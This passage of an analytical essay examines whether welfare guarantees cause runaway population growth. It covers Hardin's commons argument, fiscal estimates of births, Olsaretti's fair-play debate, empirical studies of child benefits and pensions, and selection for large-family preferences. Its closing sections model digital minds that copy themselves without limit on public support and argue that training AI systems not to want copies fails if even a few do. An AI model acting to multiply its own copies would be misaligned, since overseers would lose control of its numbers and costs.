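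In calculating the ratio, Vanhuysse and colleagues count only people living with their own minor children as parents, so a mother whose children have left home is classed as a non-parent. They also leave out how much parents enjoy their children, which matters for whether parents deserve compensation but matters less for Hardin's argument about how the cost is divided. They cite a study of six European cities in which public transfers covered less than half the direct cost of a child in 34 of the 36 combinations of city, parental income and child's age.

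This makes the problem in the cost-sharing argument smaller. In the earlier example, the parents paid $20 of the $100 that a child cost. If they paid $60, they would have only children they valued at more than $60, which would prevent many of the births that cost more than they were worth. Parents who valued a child at $80 would still have one. The incentive that Hardin described exists, but it is weaker than his pasture analogy suggests.

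### Whether a birth pays for itself

Economists estimate the effect of a birth on public finances by following an average person from cradle to grave. For each age a, they estimate the taxes the person will pay, T, the cash and medical benefits they will receive, B, and the cost of schools and other services they will use, G. They multiply the balance by the chance p of surviving to that age, and discount it at an annual rate r because money that arrives later is worth less today. The value of the birth is the sum over all ages of

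p × (T − B − G) / (1 + r)^a.

Discounting has a large effect because children use schools long before they pay taxes. At 3% a year, a dollar spent on a ten-year-old counts as 74 cents at birth, while a dollar of tax from a forty-year-old counts as 31 cents. At 6%, the figures are 56 cents and 10 cents.

*Do Baby Bonuses Increase Fertility?* (Hartley and Jaros, 2026) applies this method to the United States. At 3%, an average birth is estimated to cost the government between $163,000 and $239,000 over a lifetime, including a $7,500 payment to the parents. Of public services, the lower figure counts only those that cost more when more people use them, such as schools and prisons. The higher figure adds a share of all the others, including defence. People in the top tenth of earners are net contributors, and the break-even point is between the 76th and 84th percentiles of adult income.

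Other studies reach the opposite result at the same discount rate. ESHRE (2019), a European society for reproductive medicine, reproduces Lee and Edwards's 2001 estimates for the United States. One more birth was worth $92,000 to public finances if the parent had not finished high school and $245,000 if the parent had studied beyond it. At a 6% discount rate, only births to the most educated group still produced a gain. *Fiscal Externalities of Becoming a Parent* (Wolf, Lee and colleagues, 2011) compared parents with non-parents. According to the summary in *The Tax Advantage of Babies*, parents pay less net tax than non-parents, but the average parent contributes over $200,000 more once their children's future taxes are counted.

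The studies differ partly because they cover different lengths of time. Wolf and colleagues, quoted in The Natural Family's *The Economic Boost of Childbearing*, treat a child as the start of a line of taxpayers that yields revenue "in perpetuity". Hartley and Jaros count only one lifetime and assume that wages do not grow, and they call their estimate conservative for both reasons. Both reasons are doubtful. If the average person is a net cost, so is the average grandchild, and counting more generations makes the loss larger. Wage growth does not reduce the loss either if benefits and school spending rise along with taxes, because this has the same effect as a lower discount rate, and the losses they estimate for low and middle earners grow as the rate falls.

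A better reason to think the estimated loss is too large is that Hartley and Jaros count only some taxes. They include income tax, sales tax and the worker's share of payroll tax, but leave out property tax, corporation tax and the employer's share. A government that lost money on its average citizen would eventually have to raise taxes or cut benefits, whether or not anyone had more children. The loss would come from tax and benefit rules, which a legislature can change, and not from a physical fact like a cow's need for grass.

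So an extra child may burden or benefit other taxpayers, depending on what the child will earn and what the state will promise. This defeats the general claim that children are like extra cattle, at least for humans (copied minds might earn much less as their numbers grew). It doesn't show that a society could afford any number of children, because all these estimates are for one more birth in a society much like the present one.

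### Olsaretti's case for sharing the costs

If children benefit everybody, people who have none may be the ones taking advantage of others. The economist Nancy Folbre argues that employers gain productive workers, and retired people receive pensions funded by younger people's taxes, whether or not they raised any children. On this view children are a public good, meaning that they benefit people who did not pay to raise them and who are hard to exclude from the benefit. Folbre concludes that non-parents should help pay the cost of raising children.

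The conclusion relies on the principle of fair play, that people who benefit from a joint effort are obliged to contribute to it. Robert Nozick objected that nobody can put others in debt by giving them things they did not ask for. If neighbours take turns running a local radio station, a man who happens to hear it doesn't owe them a day's work. Parents and non-parents also don't seem to be making a joint effort, since most people have children for their own reasons.

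In *Children as Public Goods?* (2013), the philosopher Serena Olsaretti responds to this difficulty by pointing out that a state could easily exclude non-parents from many of the benefits, for instance by paying parents higher pensions. Suppose that one retired couple raised two children, another raised none, and each child now pays $20,000 a year towards pensions. If the state divides the $40,000 equally, each of the four retired people gets $10,000. If it reserved the money for the parents, they would get $20,000 each. By choosing the equal division, the state deliberately gives non-parents part of the return on the parents' work. Olsaretti calls children "socialized goods" for this reason, and concludes that a state with such a pension system must also make non-parents share the cost of raising children.

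*Fair Play, Coercion, and the Costs of Children*, a reply to Olsaretti, objects that the two children will grow old and draw pensions themselves. If each generation is the same size and the rules stay the same, each person takes out as much as they put in, and there is no surplus for the state to redistribute. Someone does have to raise the next generation if anybody is to have a pension, but this is equally true of private pensions, since savings are useless to a retired person if nobody is working. The state's pension system therefore can't be what creates the debt.

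The reply also argues that Olsaretti's principle is too broad. If everyone whom the state requires to benefit others could claim compensation, taxpayers could demand it from the poor people they support. This is a strong objection to the principle as she states it. The objection about pensions is less decisive, because it assumes a stable population and leaves open whether a child is a net gain in other conditions. Olsaretti's argument and Hardin's therefore both depend on the disputed question of whether a child is a net gain or a net cost, and an estimate that supports one argument undermines the other.

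Immigration complicates the argument further, since a country can also gain workers raised by parents abroad. Bou-Habib and Olsaretti, in *Children or Migrants as Public Goods?*, note that 254,000 children were born in Australia in 1996, and that the country admitted about 125,000 skilled immigrants the year those children turned 18. They concede that this weakens the case for paying people to have more children, but maintain that it does not weaken the case for investing in the children who are born and treating their parents fairly.

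Even if fair play requires non-parents to contribute, it may not require them to contribute to every child. Shields (2025), in *Children as Public Goods*, argues that they owe a share only of what it costs to produce the cheapest substantial public good without violating anyone's rights. If a hundred children would be enough and parents have a hundred and fifty, non-parents must help pay for only a hundred. Shields accepts that parents can impose some obligation on others by having children, but denies that they may make it as large as they like. He does not propose to limit parents' freedom to have more children, and he allows that there may be other reasons to help.

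### Claims that arise at birth

The fifty other children have claims to food, care and schooling whether or not fair play obliges anyone to share the cost, and under a guarantee the public pays if their parents do not. Olsaretti (2015), in *Featured Philosop-her*, observes that these claims make having children unlike other choices that impose costs. Riding a motorcycle without a helmet may lead to a hospital bill, but it does not create a new person with claims of their own. A child's claims continue into adult life and may include a basic minimum or an equal share of natural resources.

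Olsaretti thinks this limits how much cost-sharing even its defenders can accept. If every generation is entitled to equal shares, parents may not pass on to others the costs of "any and all children they choose to have". If a hundred couples divide an island equally and each couple raises four children, each child inherits half as much land as each parent had. This limit on parents is close to Mill's view that nobody has a right to create people for others to support. Olsaretti nevertheless rejects the opposite extreme, that parents must pay for everything because they chose to have children. In *Children as negative externalities?*, Olsaretti (2017) argues that the usual reasons for holding people responsible for their choices do not apply to the choice to have children.

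Two parts of Hardin's comparison therefore hold up. The public shares the cost of children, though parents bear a much larger share of it than his herdsmen do for their cattle. And each child becomes a claimant at birth through a decision that the other contributors did not make. This second point makes a welfare state harder to manage than a pasture. A village could tell a herdsman who grazed more cows than he was allowed to take the extra ones home, and the common would be as it was before. A state cannot undo a birth, and the child has broken no rule, so if it wants to limit the number of claims, it has to influence parents beforehand.

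## Do guarantees raise human birth rates?

Hardin assumed that sharing the cost of children would lead people to have many more of them. Economists have since measured the effect, mostly by tracking births after governments changed what they paid for each child.

### The fall in world fertility

Demographers measure fertility as the number of children the average woman would have over her lifetime at a given year's birth rates. Worldwide, it fell from about 5.3 in 1963 to about 2.2 today, according to James's *In 1963, the average woman on Earth had about 5.3 children* (2026). It was still close to five when Hardin published his essay in 1968. It was 3.31 in 1990 and 2.25 in 2024, according to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*.

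A population replaces itself at about 2.1 children per woman, or somewhat more where many children die. The world may already have fallen below that level. In *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, Aris (2026) describes a paper by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who expect world population to peak in 2056, three decades earlier than the United Nations does. According to *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time*, they warn against naming an exact year for the fall below replacement because the estimates differ by only a few hundredths of a child.

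Fertility is especially low in some of the most generous welfare states. The Nordic countries offer child allowances, long parental leave and subsidised childcare, yet in 2024 the fertility rate was between 1.4 and 1.5 children per woman in Sweden, Norway and Denmark, and about 1.25 in Finland. Without immigration, all four populations would eventually shrink.

*Malthus Was Right After All* (Boyer, 1989) lists the main explanations for why births fell as countries grew richer. Fewer children died, so parents needed fewer births to have the family they wanted. Children stopped earning wages, which made them more expensive. Women's time became more valuable, so a mother who stayed at home gave up more income. Some historians put more weight on literacy, city life and the decline of religion.

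Low birth rates in countries with generous benefits don't show that the benefits lower births, or even that they fail to raise them. These countries also have schools, contraception and well-paid jobs for women. Suppose those changes alone would reduce fertility from 5 children per woman to 1.3, and child benefits bring it back up to 1.5. The country would still have few births, although benefits had raised them by about 15%. Causation can also run the other way, since some governments increase benefits in response to low birth rates. To isolate the effect of support, researchers need to compare similar families who were offered different amounts.

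### Child allowances in English parishes

The Poor Laws that Malthus blamed for overpopulation provide one such comparison. By the 1820s many English parishes paid labourers a weekly allowance once they had a certain number of young children. Each parish set its own rules. Some started paying at the third child, others at the fourth or fifth, and some paid no allowance at all.

The usual rate was one and a half shillings a week for each eligible child, which added about 14% to a farm labourer's annual income. Boyer calculates the total for a family with births two and a half years apart. If the parish paid from the third child and stopped when fewer than three children were under ten, the third birth brought in about 63% of a year's earnings. If payments began with the fourth child, the fourth birth brought in about 34%.

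Boyer gathered records from 214 parishes in south-eastern England and compared births per hundred families between 1826 and 1830. After adjusting for labourers' income, housing, population density, infant deaths and other factors, he found that births were 25% higher in parishes that paid allowances from the third child than in parishes without allowances. They were 17% higher where payments began with the fourth child, and also where they began with the fifth or later. The last result is odd, because few families would have collected much under that rule. Boyer estimates that allowances raised the birth rate of England as a whole by 14.2% in 1824 and by 8.7% in 1832, when fewer parishes paid them.

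Huzel (1980), in *The Demographic Impact of the Old Poor Law*, had concluded the opposite. He found that births and marriages rose in most of 22 parishes after they abolished allowances. He also compared 11 parishes in Kent that supplemented wages and paid child allowances with 18 that did neither, and sorted 49 Kent parishes by their allowance rules. None of the three tests showed that allowances raised births. Boyer objects that a parish might have stopped paying because wages had risen, which would also have encouraged people to marry. He also objects that the comparisons within Kent ignored every other difference between parishes.

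Boyer's estimate is less secure than the title of his paper suggests, because it depends on how he treats infant deaths. A simpler version of his calculation gives increases of 13%, 11% and 9% instead of 25%, 17% and 17%. He also had no information on age, so a parish with many young wives would look unusually fertile. And parishes might have introduced allowances because families were already large. Boyer tested for this and found no sign of it, but his test is valid only if the share of men working in farming had no effect on births except through allowances. He notes elsewhere that other studies have often linked farm work directly to birth rates.

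Later work has mostly contradicted Malthus. Wrigley and Smith (2019), in *Malthus and the Poor Law*, used the 1851 census, the first to break the population down by age, sex and marital status. If allowances had encouraged early marriage, as Malthus believed, counties with many farm labourers and widespread allowances should have had different marriage patterns from the rest. Wrigley and Smith conclude that "Malthus was mistaken". The test is indirect because Parliament had cut back relief 17 years before the census, though older women in 1851 had married under the old system. The result also counts against Boyer, who cites evidence that fertility within marriage barely changed in this period, so that allowances would most likely have raised births through earlier marriage. Clark and Page, in *Welfare reform, 1834*, used differences between local rules to look for the social costs that Malthus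 and other economists had alleged, but found no evidence of them.

Relief can also increase the number of claimants by keeping children alive. *The new poor law and the health of the population* estimates that the cuts after 1834 raised mortality among children aged one to four by 8% to 10%. This effect matters much less in rich countries today, where nearly all children survive.

### Refusing support for another child

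Starting in the 1990s, nearly half of the American states stopped giving extra cash to mothers who had another child while on welfare. Seventeen states still had these rules, known as family caps, in 2018, according to *The Fertility Response to Cutting Child-Related Welfare*. If mothers had been having children for the money, births should have fallen.

States introduced caps on welfare benefits for additional children at different times, so Kearney (2004), in *Is There an Effect of Incremental Welfare Benefits on Fertility Behavior?*, could compare births in states with and without a cap. Using birth records for women aged 15 to 34 from 1989 to 1998, she found no decline in births due to the caps and could rule out a decline of more than 1%.

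Most women in that age range were not on welfare, so a small change overall could hide a larger one among those who were. If one birth in ten was to a welfare recipient, a 10% fall in those births would reduce the total by only 1%. Kearney therefore looked separately at groups in which many women claimed welfare, and again ruled out large declines in second and later births. In some of these groups, including unmarried women who had dropped out of high school, those births rose about a year after a cap took effect. There is no obvious reason a cap would cause this, so something else may have been changing in those states.

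The British two-child limit took away more money. Low-income families had received means-tested payments of about £3,000 a year for each child. The government stopped these payments for third and later children born from 6 April 2017, with exceptions for cases such as twins and adoption.

Reader, Portes and Patrick (2022), in *Does Cutting Child Benefits Reduce Fertility in Larger Families?*, used a survey and the records of about 3 million births in England and Wales. To separate the limit's effect from the fall in British birth rates that was already under way, they measured how third and later births changed among low-income families and subtracted the change among better-off families, whom the limit did not affect. They then made the same calculation for smaller families, who were also unaffected, and subtracted that result. This left the change specific to poor families with at least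 two children.

At first they found that the chance of such a family having another child fell by 0.36 percentage points, or about 5%. CPAG, a British child poverty charity, reports that this meant some 5,600 fewer births a year, while about 400,000 families were significantly worse off. For the published version, Reader, Portes and Patrick (2025) also looked for a sudden drop in births when the limit could first have had an effect, and now found "little to no decline".

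A summary for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, suggests that some parents didn't know about the two-child limit and that attitudes to family size are slow to change. It also suggests that parents may respond less to a cut than to an increase. When Britain raised benefits for low-income families in 1999, births among the couples most affected rose by an estimated 15%, though the estimate is very uncertain and births among single women did not rise. The government announced in November 2025 that it would abolish the limit from April 2026, so researchers will be able to see whether restoring the money raises births, even though taking it away did little to reduce them.

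### Paying people to have children

Poland introduced a monthly child benefit in 2016, partly to raise its very low birth rate. It paid 500 złoty for each child after the first, and for the first child too if the family was poor. *Universal Child Benefit and Child Poverty* (2024) finds that births rose by 6% nine months after the announcement. Each additional birth cost the government about $389,000, because for every six extra children, about a hundred who would have been born anyway also qualified. Fertility reached about 1.45 children per woman in 2017 but had fallen to 1.1 by 2024.

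The benefit had a more lasting effect on who had children. Before it began, couples in the poorer and richer halves of the population had the same birth rate, but afterwards the poorer couples' rate was substantially higher. This is what we would expect from the cost-sharing argument, because a fixed payment is a larger share of a poor family's income. This shift could also make the guarantee cost more than an estimate based only on the number of births, if children from poorer families go on to pay less tax.

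One-off payments have had effects of a similar size. The review *Reversing fertility decline in Japan with foreign pro-natalist policies, 1990–2035* reports that fertility rose by 12.8% after Australia introduced a birth payment in 2004. Canadian payments of up to $8,000 for a third child were associated with increases of 4.4% and 9%. In Spain, fertility rose by 4.7% after the government began paying €2,500 per birth in 2007, and fell by 5.7% when it cancelled the payment. That fall makes it less likely that parents generally ignore cuts, although Spain was also in a severe economic crisis at the time.

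Estimates for France are larger. Reader and colleagues describe a study in which Guy Laroque and Bernard Salanié used French data to simulate an unconditional credit of €150 a month per child. Laroque and Salanié predicted that it would raise the birth rate among women with two children by 4.7 percentage points, more than ten times the change the first British study found. Their prediction comes from a model of how families behave, not from a count of births after a real change.

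In *Expand the Child Tax Credit*, the Institute for Family Studies, which wants more births, reviews 43 studies of cash incentives and argues that paying parents can help slow a decline in births. For Hardin's prediction to hold, payments would have to cause rapid population growth.

Alaska's dividend is closer to a guaranteed minimum than any of these payments, though it is far too small to live on. Since 1982 the state has paid every resident an annual share of its oil wealth, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 in recent decades. Children qualify too, so larger families receive more. *Economic Incentives Surrounding Fertility* (Yonzan, Timilsina and Kelly, 2020) compared Alaska with a weighted average of other states that resembled it before the payments began, and found that the dividend raised fertility, especially among women aged 20 to 44, and shortened the gap between births.

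The shorter gap makes the result harder to interpret. If women still have two children each but have the second a year earlier, births rise for a while and then fall back. Some of the increase after any new payment may come from this change in timing. To find out whether women have more children overall, researchers have to follow them until they are too old to have more.

### Pensions that lowered fertility

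Where there are no pensions, parents may have children partly for support in old age. A guarantee that covers old people removes this reason, and two studies suggest it was a strong one.

Brazil extended its pension system to rural workers in the early 1990s, which more than tripled the pensions they could expect. In *Pensions and Fertility*, Danzer and Zyska compared women whose families gained from the reform with women whose families did not. The chance of having a child fell by 8% in the short run, and within 20 years women were having 1.3 fewer children over their lifetimes. The fall was largest among older women and those who already had several children, as one would expect if parents had been having their last few children as insurance for old age.

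In Namibia, pensions differed by region and ethnic group until the government extended them in the 1990s, so people who had previously had little or no pension gained most. In *The Old-Age Security Motive for Fertility*, Rossi and Godard (2019) used these differences, along with differences in women's ages at the time of the reform, to estimate its effect on fertility. They too found a substantial fall, especially towards the end of women's childbearing years.

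A guarantee for everyone, of the kind Hardin had in mind, would cover both the young and the old. Support for children would make having another child cheaper, but support in old age would make parents less dependent on their children. In a poor country without pensions, the second effect could easily be larger, in which case introducing the guarantee would slow population growth. In rich countries, most people already expect a pension, so the second effect would be small.

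Danzer and Zyska point out that, by lowering fertility, the reform will eventually leave Brazil with fewer workers to pay for its pensions, whereas Malthus and Hardin had expected too many claimants.

### How large the effect would have to be

Most studies of child benefits suggest a small positive effect on birth rates, and some find none. This supports the cost-sharing mechanism Hardin described, but whether it also supports his prediction depends on how much births would have to rise before the number of claimants grew faster than revenue.

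If women have F children each and 2.1 would replace the population, each generation is about F/2.1 times the size of the one before. With 30 years between generations, the population eventually grows each year by about

n = ln(F/2.1) / 30.

A country with a fertility rate of 1.5 births per woman, close to the Nordic level, would shrink by about 1.1% a year without immigration. The table shows what would happen if a guarantee raised births from that level.

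| Rise in births | Where researchers estimated a rise of this size | Children per woman | Population growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | US family caps (no fall when states withdrew support) | 1.50 | −1.1% |
| 6% | Poland's child benefit | 1.59 | −0.9% |
| 15% | British benefit increase of 1999, low-income couples | 1.73 | −0.7% |
| 25% | English parishes that paid from the third child | 1.88 | −0.4% |
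| 40% | None of these studies | 2.10 | 0 |
| 89% | None of these studies | 2.83 | +1.0% |

Even Boyer's highest figure would leave the population shrinking. Births would have to rise by 40% to keep it steady, and by almost 90% for the number of claimants to grow as fast as revenue in an economy growing at 1% a year.

In countries with high fertility, a smaller rise in births could make claimants outgrow revenue. By the same formula, a 25% rise in births adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual population growth, whatever the initial rate. If population was already growing by 2.5% a year and revenue by 3%, claimants would begin to outgrow revenue by about 0.2 points a year. A treasury that could pay the bill two and a half times over at the start, as in the earlier example, could still cover it for more than 350 years. Hardin's prediction would eventually come true in such a country, but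 only if fertility remained high for all that time.

These calculations extend the results to guarantees like those already studied, and under nearly all of those, parents still paid much of the cost of raising children. A state that paid for everything, including the parents' time, might get a much larger response, but there is little evidence either way. The studies also follow families for a few years or decades at most, too short a time to show whether attitudes to family size would slowly adjust to a permanent guarantee.

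### Why the effect is small

Biology limits how fast people can reproduce, but not tightly enough to protect a welfare state. A pregnancy takes nine months, usually produces one child and is possible for only about thirty years of a woman's life. If women had ten surviving children each, the formula gives population growth of about 5% a year, which doubles the population roughly every 13 years. Few economies have grown that fast for long. So birth rates are low in rich countries because people have far fewer children than they could.

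Guarantees raise birth rates partly because they help with the cost of raising children. But parents also give up earnings, free time and sleep. A couple who receive £3,000 a year for a third child still need a larger home and many years of somebody's attention. More money can pay for the home and some of the childcare, but the mother still has to go through the pregnancy, and most parents want to do much of the raising themselves. Each additional child takes more of their remaining time.

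Most people also want only a few children. China provides unusually direct evidence because its government limited births by law and then, from 2016, allowed all couples to have two children. Stanford SCCEI's *China's Fertility Decline Is Driven by What Women Want* estimates that this change added only 0.025 births per eligible woman, or about 744,000 a year across the country. Births rose only among women who already wanted two or more children, and the cost of raising them limited even that increase.

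## Do the fastest-reproducing groups come to predominate?

The selection argument concerns the minority who want many children, so the fact that most people want only a few doesn't refute it. Births could stay low for a long time while that minority is still small.

### From Darwin's grandson to an economic model

The physicist Charles Galton Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, argued in *Can Man Control His Numbers?* (1960) that people who want children for their own sake would come to predominate. Before contraception, the desire for sex was enough to produce children. Once people can have sex without having children, those who want children leave the most descendants. Darwin thought it might take hundreds of generations for this desire to become strong in everyone. The users of contraception, whom he named *Homo contracipiens*, would then have died out and been replaced by *Homo progenitivus*.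 Even a hundred generations is about 3,000 years, far longer than any government plans for.

Hardin quoted Charles Galton Darwin in 1968 under the heading "Conscience Is Self-Eliminating", but the selection Hardin feared could work much faster than the process Darwin described. Darwin's process required evolution to strengthen an instinct, whereas people already differ in how they respond to appeals to conscience, so Hardin's could begin in the next generation.

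Hansson and Stuart (1990), in *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, turned the idea into an economic model in which natural selection acts on people's preferences about work, saving, consumption and children. In the long run, everyone has the preferences that leave the most descendants, and the population is the largest that the environment can sustain. These people need not be poor. As Collins explains in *Natural selection and saving*, harsh surroundings in the model favour people who like to work and save, so a sparse population can end up with a lot of capital per head. But any preference that reduces the number of descendants disappears, including one for small families. A population might take any number of generations to reach this end state.

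### How much depends on the children who stay

Suppose that 10,000 people in a country of 10 million belong to a sect. Couples outside the sect have two surviving children, which keeps their numbers steady. Couples in the sect have six, or three for each member. Everyone marries within their own group. Some of the sect's children leave when they grow up and have two children per couple, like their neighbours. If land and food never run short, the position after ten generations, or about 300 years, is as follows:

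| Children who stay in the sect | Growth of the sect per generation | Size of the sect | Population of the country | Sect's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | × 3.0 | 590 million | 600 million | 98% |
| 90% | × 2.7 | 206 million | 252 million | 82% |
| 80% | × 2.4 | 63 million | 101 million | 63% |
| 50% | × 1.5 | 577,000 | 12.3 million | 5% |
| 30% | × 0.9 | 3,500 | 10.1 million | 0.03% |

The sect grows only if each member has, on average, more than one child who stays. With three children per member, it shrinks if fewer than a third of the children stay.

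If half the children stay, the sect never makes up more than a quarter of the country, because the people who leave keep adding to the majority. This limit would not protect a guarantee, since those who leave can claim it too. The whole population would eventually grow as fast as the sect, by 50% per generation or about 1.4% a year. Selection can therefore raise the cost of a guarantee even if the fastest-reproducing group never predominates.

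### How closely children follow their parents

In developed countries, the number of children people have is only weakly related to how many their parents had. Murphy (2013), in *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries*, used surveys from 28 countries to compare the number of siblings people aged 40 and over had with the number of children they had. The median correlation was 0.14, which means that the size of the family someone grew up in accounts for about 2% of the variation in the number of children they have.

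People had about 4% more children for each additional sibling they had, or 3% more after Murphy allowed for education and, in some of the surveys, religious attendance. In the largest set of surveys, people without siblings had an average of 1.50 children, and people with five or more siblings had 2.23, barely enough to replace themselves.

The resemblance between parents' and children's family sizes was even weaker before people controlled how many children they had. Murphy cites a correlation of 0.02 for English mothers and daughters between the mid-sixteenth and mid-nineteenth centuries. The resemblance grew as birth control spread, but has since stopped growing. Beaujouan and Solaz found in *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* (2019) that the link in France was about twice as strong for women born in the late 1920s as for women born in the 1960s.

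Genes explain some of the resemblance. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait within a population that is due to genetic differences. Researchers often estimate it by comparing how alike identical twins are with how alike non-identical twins are. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, review the estimates for family size. Among Danish women, heritability was close to zero before birth rates fell and reached 0.4 to 0.5 while they were falling. One study of Americans found a median of 0.33, and a review of research up to 1999 found an average of about 0.2. A study that compared the DNA of unrelated people also found a genetic influence.

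A child gets half its genes from each parent, so if shared genes were the only reason children resembled their parents in family size, a heritability of 0.3 would produce a correlation of roughly 0.15 between parent and child, close to what Murphy found. It does not mean that 30% of children from large families go on to have large families. Genetic influence can change quickly, as the Danish figures show, and different genes may affect family size in different countries. If a gene led to more births because its carriers often forgot to take a daily pill, for example, a long-lasting contraceptive would remove its advantage.

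Parents who have fewer children might have more descendants in the long run if they could give each child a better start and those children then had more children of their own. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) tested this in Sweden in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*. Having few children improved descendants' social position but reduced their number. The selection argument is therefore right that children of large families reproduce successfully, at least in a rich country. The argument's weakness is that most of these children do not want large families themselves.

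### Can low fertility last?

Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014), in *Correlations in fertility across generations*, modelled how fertility might change when people copy both their parents and their peers. Colleran (2016), in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, explains that 80% of the model's starting population would prefer a way of life with few children. Once people see others living this way, the practice spreads and births fall. If children reliably inherit their parents' preferences, the people who still want large families then multiply and births recover.

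If children inherit preferences less reliably and new ways of life keep appearing, low fertility can last indefinitely, as long as society changes faster than selection can catch up. A family that kept having many children after women gained access to universities and careers might have fewer when a later opportunity arose.

Collins and Page tried to put numbers on the recovery. The United Nations had assumed that once a country's fertility has fallen, it fluctuates around a fixed level. They replaced this assumption with a formula from animal breeding, in which fertility changes in each generation by

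h² × (θ − f).

Here f is the average number of children per woman, θ is the average number of children in the family that a child grows up in, and h² is heritability, which they set at 0.3. θ is larger than f because each large family adds more children to the average than a small one does. If one woman has no children and another has four, f is 2, but θ is 4 because every child grows up in a family with four children.

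With these assumptions, Collins and Page projected world fertility of 2.21 children per woman at the end of the century, compared with 1.82 without heritability. World population would reach 12.4 billion in 2100 instead of 11.3 billion. European fertility would rise to 2.46.

Under their formula, selection adds 0.3 children per woman in every generation, without limit. This is because they assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, a standard pattern for random counts, for which θ is always exactly f + 1. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, object that this conflicts with the experience of developed countries over the past half century. More recent figures support them. Finland's fertility fell from almost 1.9 in 2010 to about 1.25 in 2024. World fertility in the projection starts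 to rise only around 2060, as the blog post *How Long Will Population Fall?* notes, but fertility should have started rising much sooner in countries like Finland, where births had already fallen.

Selection could still be raising births slightly while other changes reduce them by more. Collins and Page acknowledge that new technologies or ways of life, such as artificial intelligence and virtual reality, could delay the recovery. Even if their projection is right, selection would raise the annual growth rate of the world population by only about a tenth of a percentage point up to 2100. The population would grow by about 0.6% a year, much more slowly than the world economy has been growing.

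### Religious groups with large families

Arenberg and colleagues accept that children tend to take after their parents, but argue that this is not enough to guarantee population growth, partly because groups with large families are having fewer children than they used to. They used surveys from 48 countries with nearly 45% of the world's people and 60% of its births. The number of children women had by age 30 fell over time in all but two countries. It also fell in each of 16 groups of Indian women, defined by region, religion, education, and urban or rural residence. Among Americans, both religious and non-religious women born in the 1970s had about 20% fewer children than those born in the 1940s.

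Groups also lose members. The share of Americans who describe themselves as religious fell from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019. Arenberg and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which women in a high-fertility group have 1.2 daughters each and other women have 0.33. In each generation, 80% of the group's daughters stay in it, and 25% of the other women's daughters join. The population still shrinks by a little over 1% a generation. If the high-fertility women had 1.25 daughters each, it would grow by almost 3% a generation. The example shows that growth is not inevitable, but that a small change in behaviour could bring it about.

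Some groups are well above the threshold. The Old Order Amish in North America numbered about 5,000 in 1900 and now number about 400,000, almost entirely because couples have many children and most of those children stay Amish. At that rate, about 3.5% a year, they would equal the present population of the United States in a little under 200 years. They have grown this fast with little help from the welfare state, since most refuse Social Security on religious grounds. Colleran suggests that in closed communities like theirs, what young people learn from others agrees with what their parents taught them.

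Nobody knows whether a group can maintain a high birth rate and keep most of its children in the community for two centuries. The Hutterites used to average about nine children per family, but their birth rate has fallen greatly since the 1950s. The Amish may also find it harder to keep their children in the community as they run out of affordable farmland and more of them work among outsiders.

### What copying changes

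A copy of a digital mind starts with almost exactly the same dispositions as the original, whereas a human child only partly resembles its parents. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, considered what this would mean for emulated human brains, or "uploads". He argued that because a human generation takes decades, selection on human values cannot keep up with how fast the world now changes. A copied upload needs no childhood or training, so it can start work or make further copies as soon as someone has paid for its hardware.

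It also matters less if some copies lose the disposition to copy. Human parents die, so a group has to replace its members before it can grow. An original can go on running after it has been copied. Suppose that each willing mind makes c copies a year and a share p of them are willing to make more. Meanwhile, a share d of the willing minds shut down or become unwilling. The group grows whenever

p × c > d.

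If one mind in a million copies itself once a month, every copy does the same, and the other minds never copy themselves, the copies will equal the rest of the population in 20 months. If only half the copies are willing to make more, the willing ones alone will still reach that number in 34 months. The sect in the example, which kept half its children, made up 5% of the population after 300 years. The copies can grow this fast only if hardware and money are available for every one.

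Hanson expects economics to determine which minds get copied. He imagines an uploaded contract lawyer with no strong feelings about having copies. She agrees to one if she expects it to earn enough for a life worth living, even if it must borrow to buy its own hardware. Uploads who would accept lower pay agree to more copies, and as copies multiply, wages fall to what the least demanding will accept. Most minds would soon have the values of the few originals who were willing to work for the least and valued life even when it was hard. Lenders would speed this up by looking for such people, because they would be the most likely to repay.

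Hanson thinks attitudes to death would change in the same way. A copy that could not pay its costs would lose its hardware. Some uploads would dread this, while others would think of it as losing the memories formed since they were last copied, like forgetting a party after drinking too much. The less fearful would take risks that sometimes succeeded, and Hanson expects their attitude to spread.

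### When copiers pay for their copies

In Hanson's account, selection over the long run favours lineages of uploads that spend on whatever brings the best return, whether that is more copies, new skills or time off. Uploads who avoid copying become a smaller share of the population. Those who make copies just because they like having many become more numerous for a while, but they run out of money and eventually their share shrinks too. Hardin described the same check when he conceded that improvident parents would leave few descendants if their children starved.

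A guaranteed minimum income removes the financial check on copying. Suppose it costs $1,000 a year to run a mind, and a reckless copier makes copies that can earn only $600 each. Without support, each copy loses $400 a year and shuts down when the savings run out. If the state tops up every mind's income to $1,000, all the copies keep running, at a cost to the state of $400 each per year. The reckless copier can then leave at least as many copies as a more careful mind whose copies all support themselves.

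Having to buy the hardware for each new copy limits copiers' growth only weakly if their support exceeds the cost of running them. Suppose the hardware costs $1,000 and each mind can save $100 a year from its support. Every mind can then afford a copy every ten years without earning anything. The population of copiers doubles each decade, growing about 7% a year, more than twice as fast as the world economy grows now.

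The guarantee therefore matters more for selection among copies than among humans in rich countries, whose children nearly all survive anyway. Lineages of digital minds that cannot earn enough to cover their running costs last only while they receive support. Hanson's reckless copiers would still fail eventually, but only when the treasury could no longer pay, and minds that had never made a copy would then lose their support too.

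### Designing minds that do not want copies

The makers of digital minds could try to prevent this by training AI systems not to want copies of themselves, emulating only people who dislike the idea, or changing the preferences of minds that are already running. If no mind were inclined to copy itself, selection would have no such inclination to favour. This is a strong objection to treating rapid copying as inevitable, because a mind that can copy itself won't necessarily want to.

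But every creator would have to take the same precaution. If a billion minds never copy themselves, but one mind and all its descendants do so every month, they outnumber the rest in about 30 months. Starting with a thousand such minds would shorten this to about 20 months, so making the exceptions a thousand times rarer delays the result by only ten months.

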